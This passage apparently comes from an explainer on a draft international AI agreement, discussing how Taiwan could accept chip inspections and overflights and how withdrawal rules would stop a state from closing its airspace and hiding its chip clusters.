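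Taiwan would need a special arrangement because it makes most of the world's advanced chips but could not easily join as a state. It already admits nuclear inspectors through an agreement with the United States and the IAEA, and the drafters propose something similar for AI. Flights would be harder to arrange than inspections. China claims Taiwan's airspace, so even asking Taipei for permission to fly would imply a position on who governs the island.

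A party might also leave the agreement in order to close its airspace. The Scher draft requires a state to give 12 months' notice of withdrawal and, during that time, to give up its large chip clusters or disable them under supervision. Flights should continue until inspectors confirm that it has done so. Otherwise a state could announce its withdrawal, stop the flights immediately and use the remaining months to move its chips somewhere that nobody had photographed.
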